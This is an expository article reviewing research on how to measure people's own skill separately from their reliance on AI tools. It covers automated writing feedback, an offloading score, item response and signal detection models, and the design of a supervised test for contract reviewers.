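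*How Do EFL Learners Process and Uptake Criterion Automated Corrective Feedback?* (Hoang and Storch, 2024) lists acceptance rates from other studies that range from 11.5% to 73%. The highest, Lavolette's figure for correctly labelled errors, counts any related change, even one that did not fix the problem. The paper also describes a 2018 experiment by Ranalli in which 82 learners corrected errors with automated feedback. Learners with more advanced English were not significantly more accurate than the others, so a teacher could have learned little from the corrections about who knew more.

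### Whether the accuracy carries over

A teacher can test whether learners understand a rule by seeing whether they apply it in new writing. Lavolette and colleagues compared the first drafts of students' first and last essays, which the students wrote before getting any feedback on them. Between those two essays, the share of Criterion's correct flags that students acted on rose from 66% to 85% among those who got feedback immediately, and from 69% to 79% among those who waited for it. But the share of error-free sentences in their first drafts did not improve. It went from 76% to 74% in one group and from 78% to 73% in the other, and neither fall was statistically significant. The study had no group without Criterion, so it cannot show whether the students would have done better with another kind of feedback.

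Hoang's study, which did have a comparison group, followed 81 English majors in Vietnam through a 15-week course. Some revised their practice essays with Criterion before handing them to the teacher, while the rest wrote on paper and received only the teacher's comments. The Criterion group gained no significant advantage in overall accuracy or in avoiding the five kinds of error that Criterion flagged most, such as missing articles and plurals. However, the students had only three practice sessions, which may have been too few to change their writing.

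Gao and Ma (2019), in *The effect of two forms of computer-automated metalinguistic corrective feedback*, studied 117 learners of English, some of whom received automated explanations of their mistakes while correcting past-tense errors. These learners did better on a second correction test, taken without feedback, than learners who had done the same exercises without explanations. But when everyone wrote something new, either straight afterwards or two weeks later, the groups had improved about equally.

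The learners had studied the past tense before the experiment. Someone correcting a list of faulty sentences knows to look for errors, but someone writing a story is thinking about the story and may fail to use a rule she understands. A correction exercise may therefore be a better test of whether a learner knows the rule, and a new essay may be a better test of whether she uses it unprompted.

A meta-analysis of 33 studies, *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* (2026), found a similar difference between short-term and lasting gains. Automated feedback improved grammar, spelling and other surface features by 0.31 standard deviations on tests at the end of the studies, but the effect was −0.02 on later tests. Gains in structure and content lasted, with effects of 0.31 standard deviations at first and 0.54 later. The gains transferred only slightly to new writing tasks.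 Automated feedback can therefore teach people something, but fewer errors in a text are weak evidence that its writer has learned the grammar.

The kind of explanation a tool gives may also affect learning. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 628 people in which an AI recommended exercises. Some participants saw the reasons for its choice. Others saw how its choice differed from the one a typical person would probably make. A grammar checker that gave the second kind of explanation might show why "me" is correct after "between" and also why "I" sounds right to many people.

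Both groups made about equally accurate decisions with the AI's help, but the group that saw the contrast improved more at making decisions alone. Measuring only assisted decisions would have missed this difference. People also improved more when the contrast was with a predicted choice than with a randomly chosen one, but that difference was only marginally significant, so it's uncertain whether predicting people's mistakes mattered. The experiment measured only short-term learning.

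### Asking people to explain

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested what happens when students have to justify accepting or rejecting a suggestion. Students in a data science course spent 20 minutes writing a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 then produced eight suggestions for each. The researchers had arranged for four of the eight to be flawed:

- One cited an invented or misapplied theory, with fictitious references.
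- One recommended irrelevant data.
- One drew an illogical conclusion from the possible results.
- One moved the main hypothesis behind a long introduction, which does not suit a proposal.

The main comparison covered 129 students, some of whom had to write a reason for each decision.

| | Accepted sound suggestions | Accepted flawed suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reason required | 81% | 65% |
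| Written reason required | 86% | 41% |

Writing down reasons widened the gap between the two acceptance rates from 16 points to 45. This is a better result than that of the meal experiment described earlier, where making people stop and think seems to have led them to reject some good advice as well as bad.

Tao and colleagues found that students often engaged with the task superficially and that their answers showed gaps in their knowledge of the subject. Requiring students to give reasons improved their decisions without ensuring that they understood them. It also changed the behaviour that a tester might want to measure, as asking for an answer first does.

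Explanations can lead a tester to underrate or overrate a writer. Many native speakers choose "me" correctly but could not say what an object pronoun is. Another writer might repeat the checker's explanation word for word without being able to apply it. Tao and colleagues mention that some Australian instructors require students to keep a log justifying each decision about an AI's output in 50 to 75 words, but students who complete the log at home can have a chatbot write it. A tester can avoid most of these problems by asking for an explanation under supervision, and then for a correction to a sentence the candidate has not seen before.

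### Watching people work

A screen recording shows which flags a writer opened, what she changed and how long she took. To learn why she made each decision, researchers often replay the recording to her and ask. Ranalli (2021), in *L2 student engagement with automated feedback on writing*, did this with six Mandarin-speaking university students who used Grammarly on their own coursework. The students treated Grammarly as a proofreader rather than a teacher, perhaps because most of its flags came with a ready correction. Their trust in the feedback explained their behaviour better than their English proficiency did.

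In a similar study of two Grammarly users, Koltovskaia (2020) found that one questioned the suggestions but did little to check them, while the other accepted them blindly. Both made a moderate number of changes, so an examiner could not have told them apart by how much they edited.

Hoang asked 14 students to think aloud as they revised, and found that some who left a flagged passage alone had considered the flag first. Earlier researchers had assumed that such students ignored the feedback. Hoang's students also thought harder about unhelpful feedback than about clear corrections. But talking through each decision may have made them more careful than usual, and studies this small cannot show how common these habits are.

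Accepting a suggestion quickly is not reliable evidence of carelessness. A copy-editor who has mistyped "between you and I" needs only a second to recognise that the correction is right, and someone who never reads the suggestions can accept it just as fast. Native speakers also accept Grammarly's suggestions, and El Ebyary (2022) found that they responded to its flags in much the same way as non-native writers did.

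Long pauses are ambiguous as well. Liu and Yu (2022), in *L2 learners' engagement with automated feedback*, tracked the eye movements of 24 Chinese learners of English. According to Hoang and Storch's summary, the learners spent more time and effort on feedback that hinted at a problem than on feedback that supplied the correction, but they acted on a smaller share of the hints, and fewer of the resulting changes were right. They probably took longer because they were stuck.

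Response times are more informative when a tester compares the same person's times across different recommendations. In the life-support simulation, only the students who caught the wrong diagnosis had slowed down. An expert editor might accept good corrections quickly but slow down at a wrong one or refuse it, while an inattentive writer would accept both at the same speed.

### The Offloading Score

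Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, use recordings to estimate how much of a task a person handed over to an AI. Their method has four stages:

1. Software records keystrokes, clicks and screenshots, and a language model groups them into steps such as "write the login page" or "test the timer".
2. A language model identifies the steps that involved AI.
3. It replaces each of those with the steps that an average user would have needed to reach the same result without AI.
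4. The researchers calculate the share of steps that the AI saved.

If a person took *n* steps with the AI and would have needed *m* without it, then

offloading score = (m − n) ÷ m

Suppose the applicant revises her cover letter in twelve steps, two of which involve a chatbot. In one, she asks it to rewrite her opening paragraph, which would have taken her five steps of planning, drafting and rereading. In the other, she asks about "between you and I", which would have taken three steps with a grammar book. Without the chatbot she would have needed 10 + 5 + 3 = 18 steps. Using it saved her 6 steps, so her score is 6 ÷ 18, or 0.33. Another applicant has the chatbot write the whole letter, which replaces fifteen steps with one, and takes three more steps to check and send it.

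| | Steps taken (n) | Steps without AI (m) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks for help twice | 12 | 18 | 0.33 |
| Asks for help twice, then tries the rule in two new sentences | 14 | 20 | 0.30 |
| Has the chatbot write the letter | 4 | 18 | 0.78 |

The score separates the first applicant from the last even if their letters are equally good. It barely changes in the middle row, although trying out the rule would do the most to help her understand it.

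Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 freelance programmers who built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools when they are short of time, so a good measure should give the one-hour group higher scores. That group averaged 0.45, compared with 0.31 for the four-hour group. The groups did not differ reliably in the share of AI-written code they kept, the time they spent using AI, or the mental effort they reported.

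This is useful evidence for the score, but a simpler measure, the share of steps that involved AI at all, did nearly as well. That share was 16.4% in the hurried group and 9.7% in the other, also a statistically significant difference. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reconstructing the missing steps adds much.

Afterwards, the programmers answered ten questions about how their own application worked. Those with higher offloading scores tended to understand it slightly less well, but the correlation (−0.145) was too weak to distinguish from zero with 40 people. It strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers excluded eleven programmers who had moderate or high offloading scores but understood their application well. Some strengthening was inevitable, because these programmers most clearly contradicted the trend. The deadline could also explain part of any link, since programmers with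 one hour had less time to learn how their code worked, however much they relied on AI.

Five of the eleven exceptions said they had used AI for features they did not know how to build, and one described planning the work with it in a long exchange. They seem to have used AI partly to learn, like the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study who asked about concepts. But the score is least trustworthy for people like these, because it depends on the assumption that they could have completed the same steps alone. Human judges found more than 85% of a sample of the reconstructed steps plausible, which shows that someone could have worked that way but does not establish that a particular programmer could have.

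Testers can calculate the score without knowing a task's right answer, so it suits open-ended work such as programming or writing. The score estimates how much work people hand over. Testers still have to ask people questions to find out what they understood, as Padmakumar and colleagues did.

### What people believe about their own skill

Asking people how much they have learned is easier than testing them, but it can be misleading. Hoang's students liked Criterion, although tests showed no significant improvement in their accuracy. They mostly praised it for being fast, systematic and thorough, which may well have been true, but their satisfaction was not evidence that they had learned. The chatbot users in the reasoning experiments were also more confident than their results justified.

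Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 156 Pakistani students in which 35% said they accepted AI suggestions for academic writing without critical evaluation. Self-reports like this are accurate only if people notice when they are not paying attention. Some students in the life-support simulation opened every reading but missed the contradiction, and they could honestly have said they had checked.

In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions with advice from an AI. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI less than others did, and lost marks by ignoring good advice. Some of them may only have been unlucky, since anyone who scores unexpectedly badly will appear to have been overconfident. Still, the result is a reason not to treat low confidence as a sign of overreliance or high confidence as a sign of skill,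 because someone who rejects every suggestion may be either skilled or overconfident.

Gaole He and colleagues also tried to correct people's opinions of their own ability with a tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained their mistakes. The tutorial made their self-assessments more accurate, but it did not produce a statistically significant overall improvement in how they used the AI. People who had underestimated themselves did worse afterwards. The researchers suggest that these people learned they were better than they had thought and then became too ready to believe they were better than the AI.

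## Statistical models that estimate skill and reliance separately

People are poor judges of their own skill, so a tester has to estimate it from their answers. A statistical model can estimate skill and reliance together, but only if the data include some answers that people gave without automated recommendations. From assisted answers alone, no model could distinguish a skilled person from someone who knew far less but got identical results.

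### Item response theory

Two applicants each get seven items out of ten right, but on different grammar tests. If one test was harder, equal scores do not mean equal ability. Item response theory, a standard method in educational testing, handles this by placing people and items on a single scale. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between the person's ability and the item's difficulty:

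log-odds of a right answer = ability − difficulty

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a right answer |
| --- | --- |
| −2 | 12% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |

Nobody observes a person's ability or an item's difficulty directly, so software estimates both by looking for the values that best account for who got which items right. This works as long as different people answer some of the same items.

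A single-ability model assumes that one ability explains why some people do better than others. When people use a tool, they also differ in how readily they follow it. If a tester fitted this model to assisted answers, one sign that the assumption had failed would be that the people who did best where the tool was right did unexpectedly badly where it was wrong.

### Ability alone and ability with AI

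Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, give each person two abilities instead of one:

alone: log-odds of a right answer = θ − β

with AI: log-odds of a right answer = κ − (β + γ)

Here θ is the person's ability working alone, and κ is her ability with AI. β is the question's difficulty for someone working alone, and γ is how much having the AI changes that difficulty.

The data from an experiment by Chang and colleagues contain 11,008 answers from 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. People first answered three questions alone, then nine others with a randomly chosen chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. A model with two abilities predicted answers left out of the fitting clearly better than a model with one.

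The correlation between solo ability and ability with AI was 0.34 in the full sample and 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone. The higher figure is probably more accurate because it is based on a better measure of solo ability. Even at 0.79, the top of its 95% interval, solo ability would leave about 38% of the variation in ability with AI unexplained.

However, κ covers everything that affects a person's results with the AI, including subject knowledge, the questions she asks it and her decisions about what to accept, so an employer should not read it as a measure of reliance. The estimates are also too rough for judging individuals. With three solo answers per person, the typical uncertainty about one person's solo ability (0.91 on the model's scale) was larger than the standard deviation of ability across people (0.85). Riedl and Weidmann therefore make no claims about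 individuals.

The model's most important assumption is that each person has one level of ability with AI across all questions. If some people gained mainly on hard questions and others on easy ones, the model's errors would follow that pattern. Riedl and Weidmann found no such pattern, though their test could reliably detect it only if it made up at least 16% of the variance in people's gains. Practice could also have inflated the gains, since everyone worked alone first. But another group that answered a second set of questions alone did slightly worse on it, which suggests tiredness rather than practice.

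It is less clear what the second ability consists of. A language model rated people's messages for signs that they were considering what the chatbot knew or needed to be told. Higher ratings predicted better results with AI more strongly than without it, but the uncertainty interval for the difference barely excluded zero. Greetings and thanks also raised the ratings, and a narrower rating that left them out gave a clearer result.

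### Whether people were copying

Llama alone answered only 39% of the questions correctly, while people working alone answered 55.5% correctly. Copying all of Llama's answers would have lowered people's scores, but working with it raised them by an estimated 16 percentage points (and 24 with GPT-4o), so people were not copying indiscriminately.

They may still have been copying selectively, as Frank does. Suppose a person knows 55.5% of the answers and takes Llama's answer on the rest, where Llama is right 39% of the time. She would score about 73%, a gain of 17 points. In practice she would gain less, because questions that people found hard tended to be hard for Llama too.

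Riedl and Weidmann's main evidence that people did more than copy the AI's answers comes from questions the AI could not solve alone, on which people still did better with the AI than without it. For someone with a 50% chance of answering correctly alone, the estimated gain would raise that chance to 69%, compared with 80% on questions the AI could solve. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because "could not solve" meant that the AI was right no more than half the time when tested alone, so an answer copied from it would sometimes have been correct.

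A better test uses the people who answered before consulting the chatbot. The researchers added the retention and correction rates described earlier, using cases where only the person or only the AI was right. The two rates add up to 1 for anyone who switches without regard to who is right. Someone who switches 30% of the time, for instance, corrects 30% of her errors and keeps 70% of her right answers. The total here was 1.47, so these people could evidently tell good answers from bad ones to a useful degree. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, the total was barely above 1.

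That is still consistent with people with good judgement copying selectively. The most direct evidence of gains beyond selective copying comes from questions that both the person and the AI would probably have missed alone. On these, people with AI did 4.6 points better (95% interval 0.9 to 8.1) than they would have done by always taking the answer of whichever was more accurate. The conversations therefore probably produced some right answers that neither would have reached alone, but perhaps not many.

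### Deference as a personal trait

Riedl and Weidmann also analysed 65,840 answers from the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which 1,621 people classified reviews or answered LSAT questions. Some worked alone, while the others saw an AI's answer but could not discuss it.

| Task | AI right | People alone | People with AI | Change where AI was right | Change where AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
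| Book reviews | 84% | 87.7% | 91.2% | +6.3 points | −10.9 points |
| Beer reviews | 84% | 81.5% | 88.9% | +11.3 points | −13.2 points |
| LSAT questions | 65% | 58.2% | 69.3% | +24.7 points | −14.2 points |

People with the AI did worse than people without it on each of the 23 items the AI answered incorrectly.

Riedl and Weidmann take the contrast as evidence that conversation brings gains one-way advice does not, but other differences between the experiments could help explain it. In the one-way experiments, a "wrong" item is one where people saw a wrong answer. In the conversations, it is one the AI usually got wrong when tested alone, so the AI may well have given some people the right answer. The tasks and the AI systems also differed.

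To see how individuals responded to advice, the researchers fitted another item response model. Slightly simplified, it is:

AI right: log-odds of a right answer = item effect + judgement + deference

AI wrong: log-odds of a right answer = item effect + judgement − deference

A person with high deference does better than others when the AI is right and worse when it is wrong. People varied nearly as much in deference as in judgement for beer reviews (standard deviations of 0.67 and 0.74 on the log-odds scale) and LSAT questions (0.73 and 0.77), but about half as much for book reviews.

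An assisted score therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. In a hypothetical example with the item effect set at zero, one candidate, Nora, has a judgement of 1 and a deference of 2, while another, Sam, has a judgement of 1.5 and a deference of 0.5.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Score, AI 90% accurate | Score, AI 60% accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nora | 95% | 27% | 88% | 68% |
| Sam | 88% | 73% | 87% | 82% |

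As with Ruth and Tom, a change in the tool's accuracy reverses the ranking, so a score earned with one version of the software may not predict performance with the next.

To fit this model, a tester must know which advice was wrong and have many answers from each person. Because the model does not require unaided answers, its "judgement" measure is average performance across right and wrong advice, not unaided ability, so Helen and Frank would get identical results. Seven or eight wrong recommendations per person are too few to measure individual deference precisely.

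The model counts a person's tendency to be right when the AI is right and wrong when it is wrong as deference. Someone who independently makes the same mistakes as the AI would therefore look deferential. A tester could check for this by fitting the same equations to people who worked without the AI's advice, since any "deference" they showed would have to come from something else. The forecast for Nora and Sam also assumes that people would defer just as much to a worse AI, but they might defer less if they noticed its mistakes.

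### Relying too much, or on the wrong items

Nora's deference does not show whether she defers on the right items. Guo and colleagues split a person's lost marks into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong items.

Joan, from the earlier example, answered 60 of 100 yes/no items correctly at first and 78 after seeing advice from a tool that got 80 right. She and the tool disagreed on 44 items, and she switched to its answer on 30 of them. Suppose the disagreements were of two kinds that she could have told apart.

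| Topic | Disagreements | Tool right | Joan right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar to Joan | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| Familiar to Joan | 14 | 4 | 10 |

An ideal decision-maker with Joan's first answers would follow the tool on every unfamiliar topic and keep her own answer on every familiar one. She would get 86 items right: 38 where Joan and the tool disagreed, and the 48 where both were right from the start. Joan switched on 30 items, as the ideal decision-maker would, but not the same 30. Peter gives the same first answers as Joan but follows the tool on only 15 items, all on unfamiliar topics, and can expect to score 73.

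To separate the losses, Guo and colleagues work out the best score that anyone could get while switching as often as the person did.

| | Items switched | Best score at that rate | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joan | 30 | 86 | 78 | 0 | 8 |
| Peter | 15 | 73 | 73 | 13 | 0 |

Telling Peter that the tool is more accurate than he is might help him, but it would do little for Joan, who needs to learn when the tool goes wrong. To compare tasks, the researchers then divide each loss by the marks an ideal decision-maker would gain over using the better of the two sources alone, which is 86 − 80 = 6 here.

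This method needs first answers, advice, final answers and the correct answers. It also needs an assumption about what the person could have known, which can heavily affect the results. If every item is a different text, there may be no obvious way to group them, and an "ideal" decision-maker fitted to the data will choose with hindsight between the person's answer and the advice on each item. By that standard, Joan should have scored 92, with a reliance loss of 2 marks and a discrimination loss of 12. Guo and colleagues treat the hindsight version as an upper limit and group similar items to get a lower limit, and their conclusions held under both. If an ideal score falls sharply on items left out of the fitting, it depended on hindsight.

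In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. A reanalysis found that people who answered before seeing the AI's advice had a lower reliance loss than people who saw it at once, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first may bring people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose when to rely.

### Signal detection models

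Signal detection theory makes a similar separation for yes/no judgements. For example, an editor checking sentences for errors gets some impression, strong or weak, that each one is faulty. The impression is usually stronger for faulty sentences, but some correct ones look odd and some faulty ones look fine. She reports an error when the impression is stronger than a cut-off, called her criterion.

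Her hit rate is the share of faulty sentences she reports, and her false-alarm rate is the share of correct sentences she reports. With *z* converting each rate into a position on a bell curve, the theory defines two quantities:

sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Sensitivity measures how well a person can tell faulty sentences from correct ones. A negative criterion means the person reports errors readily, and a positive one means they need stronger evidence before reporting an error. In the contingent-criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985, an aid changes the criterion but not sensitivity.

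| What the checker does | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flags the sentence | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
| Is switched off | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Leaves the sentence unmarked | 69% | 7% | 2 | +0.5 |

The distance between the top and bottom criteria measures the checker's reliance. A tester needs to know which sentences were faulty and what the checker did with each. The test should also include some unaided items to check that sensitivity stays the same.

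In all three of Bartlett and McCarley's experiments with coloured dots, the distance was about 1.3, roughly half the best distance for an aid that accurate. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) calls such undersized adjustments "sluggish". But Bartlett and McCarley point out that a shift in criterion does not prove that people adjust a cut-off, because any habit of agreeing with the aid would also produce a shift. A wrong model may fit one measure but miss another. When Bartlett and McCarley assumed that people deferred to the aid 93% of the time, matching its accuracy, they predicted overall sensitivity well but expected much larger shifts in criterion than people showed.

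In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, with or without help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's recommendations did not reliably change accuracy or sensitivity, but they lowered people's criterion for saying that the theme was present. Benk and Miller conclude that people needed less evidence. However, people working alone were strongly inclined to say that the theme was absent. If the AI said "present" more often than they did, copying it some of the time would have produced the same shift without changing how much evidence people needed.

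Berger and colleagues apply signal detection theory to the advice itself. Sensitivity (d′) is how well people tell right advice from wrong, and the criterion (c) is their reluctance to accept advice that contradicts them. With the acceptance rates reported earlier, 34% for right advice and 20% for wrong, d′ is only about 0.43 and c is 0.63. Joan, who accepted 75% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, has a d′ of 0.67 and a c of −0.34. She is a little better at telling right advice from wrong and far more willing to accept advice. Berger and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling right advice from wrong and accept too little advice.

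This version requires the answers people give before seeing the advice. It assumes that willingness to accept advice can change while discrimination (d′) stays the same. A tester could check this by raising the penalty for accepting incorrect advice. People should then accept both correct and incorrect advice less often, with d′ unchanged. If d′ also changes, the model is not separating discrimination from willingness to accept advice.

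### Inferring reliance without first answers

Asking people to answer before they see advice can change how they use it. In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) avoid this by estimating what each person would have answered without the AI. Sixty people sorted blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as "dog" or "oven". In alternating blocks, they saw an AI's suggestions beside 192 of the pictures and worked alone on the other 64.

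An item response model fitted to the unaided answers gives *p*, the chance that a particular person would get a particular picture right alone. It also allows some pictures to separate strong from weak performers more sharply than others. If *r* is the chance that she switches to the AI's answer when it differs from her own, then

AI right: chance of a right final answer = p + (1 − p)·r

AI wrong: chance of a right final answer = p·(1 − r)

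The equations are the same as in the simple algebraic model, but the person's accuracy without the AI can now be estimated from their unaided answers. If a person would get 60% of some pictures right alone and gets 84% right when the AI is right, then 0.84 = 0.6 + 0.4*r*, and *r* is 0.6. Tejeda and colleagues also let *r* vary with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the AI's overall accuracy.

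The researchers checked the method against another 75 people who did answer first, so their switches were visible. The inferred and observed patterns were similar. People switched most when they were unsure and the AI was confident, and they followed accurate AIs more than inaccurate ones. This similarity supports the method for groups, but it does not show that the estimate for any one person was right, because the two experiments used different people.

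Participants also used the advice well, scoring better than 87% to 97% of all possible switching policies, depending on the AI. Outscoring most policies is easier than it may seem, because they include absurd ones, such as trusting the AI only when it is unsure. Participants got feedback after every picture and were judging everyday objects, so they had unusually good information about both the AI's ability and their own.

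The method works only if people think about a picture the same way whether or not advice is on the screen. If they stop trying when the AI is on, *p* will be too high for the assisted pictures. The estimates of *r* will then be too low where the AI was right and too high where it was wrong.

Tejeda and colleagues also assume that a person who is wrong is equally likely to pick any of the 15 wrong categories. But people and AIs may both mistake a blurred cat for a dog, and the model would then count some shared mistakes as switching. A tester can check for this in the unaided blocks by comparing people's wrong answers with the suggestions the AI would have made. Someone with a 40% chance of being right should match a wrong suggestion by accident only 4% of the time. A much higher rate would mean the model overstates reliance.

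Other researchers have tried to model reliance more realistically. Boidot argues that Tejeda's table of switching rates needs refinement to explain some unexpected results. *Mix and Match* treats the population as a mixture of distinct types of decision-maker. This helps researchers infer a person's habits from a few answers, but it could mislead them about someone who fits none of the types.

Tejeda's model also assumes that each person's habits stay fixed for the whole session. Li, Lu and Yin, in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, instead use a Markov model, in which a person's current state affects her next one. That seems to fit the life-support simulation better, since students who had seen the aid fail once were much less likely to follow its next mistake. A tester who uses a fixed rate can at least estimate it separately for the first and second halves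 of the test. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, a single rate does not describe the candidate's reliance.

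## Designing a test that reports both skill and reliance

A tester has to decide what the score should mean before choosing a statistical model. Some people think workers will always have the tool, so the skill that counts is how well they do with it. Others think workers still need skill of their own, because tools make mistakes and sometimes fail, and because today's beginners will have to catch those mistakes later.

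### The calculator comparison

People who take the first view often point to calculators. Few employers care whether an accountant can do long division by hand, and an accounting exam that banned calculators would penalize slow arithmetic, which has little to do with the job.

But a working calculator gives the right answer to any sum, so nobody needs long division to catch its mistakes. An AI checker gets some items wrong, usually without any sign of which. A calculator user also has to decide which sum to do, whereas a student can give a chatbot the whole word problem. Even with calculators, examiners still test unaided skill. England's GCSE mathematics exam, which most pupils take at 16, bans calculators in one of its three papers.

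Yao argues that losing routine skills matters where AI is weakest or absent, but accepts that the loss would look harmless if AI were always available and reliable. In one experiment Yao cites, consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19% less likely to reach the right answer. Newer models would handle more such tasks, but someone still has to recognise the ones they can't.

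On the separate question of training, Yao also describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, in which AI improved their drafting while they had it. On a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers did better than a comparison group. The junior lawyers gained nothing on average, but more of them did either well or badly, perhaps because AI had taught some of them and done the work for others. Their employers could not have told from the assisted drafts which of them had learned.

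### When the tool is far better than the person

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step by asking questions and ordering tests. On 304 very hard published cases, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could consult textbooks and search the internet. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time and the doctors 47%. The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) adds that doctors without reference materials got 22% of the hard cases right. It also cites TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams normally handle cases like these.

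The doctors in the study worked without the AI. If a licensing board let doctors use it in an exam of similar hard cases, a candidate who copied every one of its diagnoses would score about 83%, whatever she knew. A doctor who worked alone and scored twice the study's average would get 72%.

Judged only by joint performance, the doctor who copies the AI would be better for patients on these cases. But a hospital that employs a doctor to check the AI needs her to be right on the 17% of cases it gets wrong, and an average score does not show whether she would be. If she gets the same cases wrong as the AI, even a good unaided score will overstate her value as a check. A test for this role should therefore include cases that the tool actually got wrong.

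### What employers lost when applicants had ChatGPT

Employers already judge people on assisted work when they read cover letters. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that access to an AI writing tool on an online labour platform made workers' letters more closely tailored to the job (by 0.16 standard deviations) and raised their chance of a callback by 5.2%. The extra callbacks are not evidence that those workers were better at the job.

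Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, tested whether evaluators could still recognise experience when writers could use ChatGPT. They recruited 343 people to write pitches in 2023. Each job applicant had worked in either data science or management consulting but wrote pitches for both, first alone and then with the option to rewrite them using ChatGPT. Entrepreneurs did the same with business ideas in retail and education. Then 801 people with hiring or investing experience read eight pitches each and estimated the chance that each writer had worked in the field. These evaluators knew which writers could have used ChatGPT.

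| | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average rating of the pitch (out of 5) | 2.83 | 2.91 |
| Variance of the ratings | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| Average squared error in judging experience | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Amount evaluators would pay for a further check | $37.27 | $39.37 |

The pitches became slightly better and more alike. Cowgill and colleagues report that screening errors rose by 4% to 9%, but the evidence for this is mixed. The 9% comes from the logarithm of the squared error, while the change in the squared error itself was too small to distinguish from zero. The 4% is a rise in evaluators' uncertainty, which matches their actual error only if they judge their own uncertainty well.

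Evaluators did not judge writers' experience well. The pitches were a poor signal of experience even without ChatGPT, and ChatGPT weakened that signal further. Half of the pitches came from people with experience, so an evaluator who answered "50%" every time would have had a squared error of 0.25, better than the evaluators' 0.30. Across the whole experiment, evaluators put the chance that the writer had experience above 60% for 36% of the pitches by experienced writers and 32% of those by inexperienced ones.

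The effect also depended on the writer. Among people from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT improved experienced writers' pitches more than inexperienced writers' pitches, and some evidence suggests that evaluators became more accurate. In the model from *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, access to AI hides differences in expertise when it helps everyone about equally or helps novices somewhat more, and reveals them when it helps experts much more.

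Asking applicants for more written material may not solve the problem. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) models an employer whose applicants differ both in quality and in how easily they can produce a flattering report. As the differences in ease grow, the socially best screening rules lead to almost the same hires as selecting on observable quality alone. When Cowgill and colleagues asked evaluators what they would prefer to a pitch, the most common answer in hiring was an interview. Employers could also have applicants do a sample of the job under supervision.

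### A test for contract reviewers

Suppose a company is hiring someone to review contracts from suppliers. The reviewer compares each clause with the company's rules and then approves it, asks the supplier to change it or refers it to a lawyer. An AI checker recommends one of these three actions. During the test, candidates can look up the rules in a short handbook, so they always have evidence against a wrong recommendation. A supervisor watches, because scores from unsupervised tests can rise while ability falls.

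The test has three parts:

1. **Unaided block.** Candidates judge 40 clauses with the checker off.
2. **Assisted block.** Candidates judge 60 more clauses. On each, they answer, see the checker's recommendation and then give a final answer. The recommendation is wrong on 12.
3. **Delayed unaided block.** After a paid trial month working with the checker, candidates judge 40 clauses without it, from a kind of contract they have not handled before.

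The last block comes later and uses new material because a person may do well on familiar clauses by remembering the answers. Fan similarly defines unaided capability to include retention over time and transfer to new problems.

On six of the wrong-advice items, the checker recommends approving a clause that breaks the rules, and on the other six it objects to a clause that is fine. The company could use the checker's real mistakes, which best represent the job but may involve unusually hard clauses. Or it could choose clauses at random and alter the recommendations. This makes the clauses with wrong advice and those with correct advice equally hard on average, but it may produce mistakes the checker would never make. Because the test records first answers, the company can use real mistakes and still see whether those clauses were harder.

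Peh and colleagues argue that a test must measure both whether people catch an AI's errors and whether they leave its correct output alone. They add that people must recognise which decisions are someone else's to make, however confidently the AI offers to make them. The test therefore includes a few clauses that only a lawyer may approve, and the checker wrongly recommends approving some of them.

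### Two candidates with the same assisted score

Here are invented results for two candidates, Irene and Paul.

| | Irene | Paul |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided block | 30 of 40 (75%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Assisted block, first answers right | 44 of 60 (73%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| Assisted block, final answers right | 49 of 60 (82%) | 49 of 60 (82%) |
| Final answers right where the checker was right | 42 of 48 (88%) | 47 of 48 (98%) |
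| Final answers right where the checker was wrong | 7 of 12 (58%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Wrong first answers corrected after right advice | 6 of 12 (50%) | 20 of 21 (95%) |
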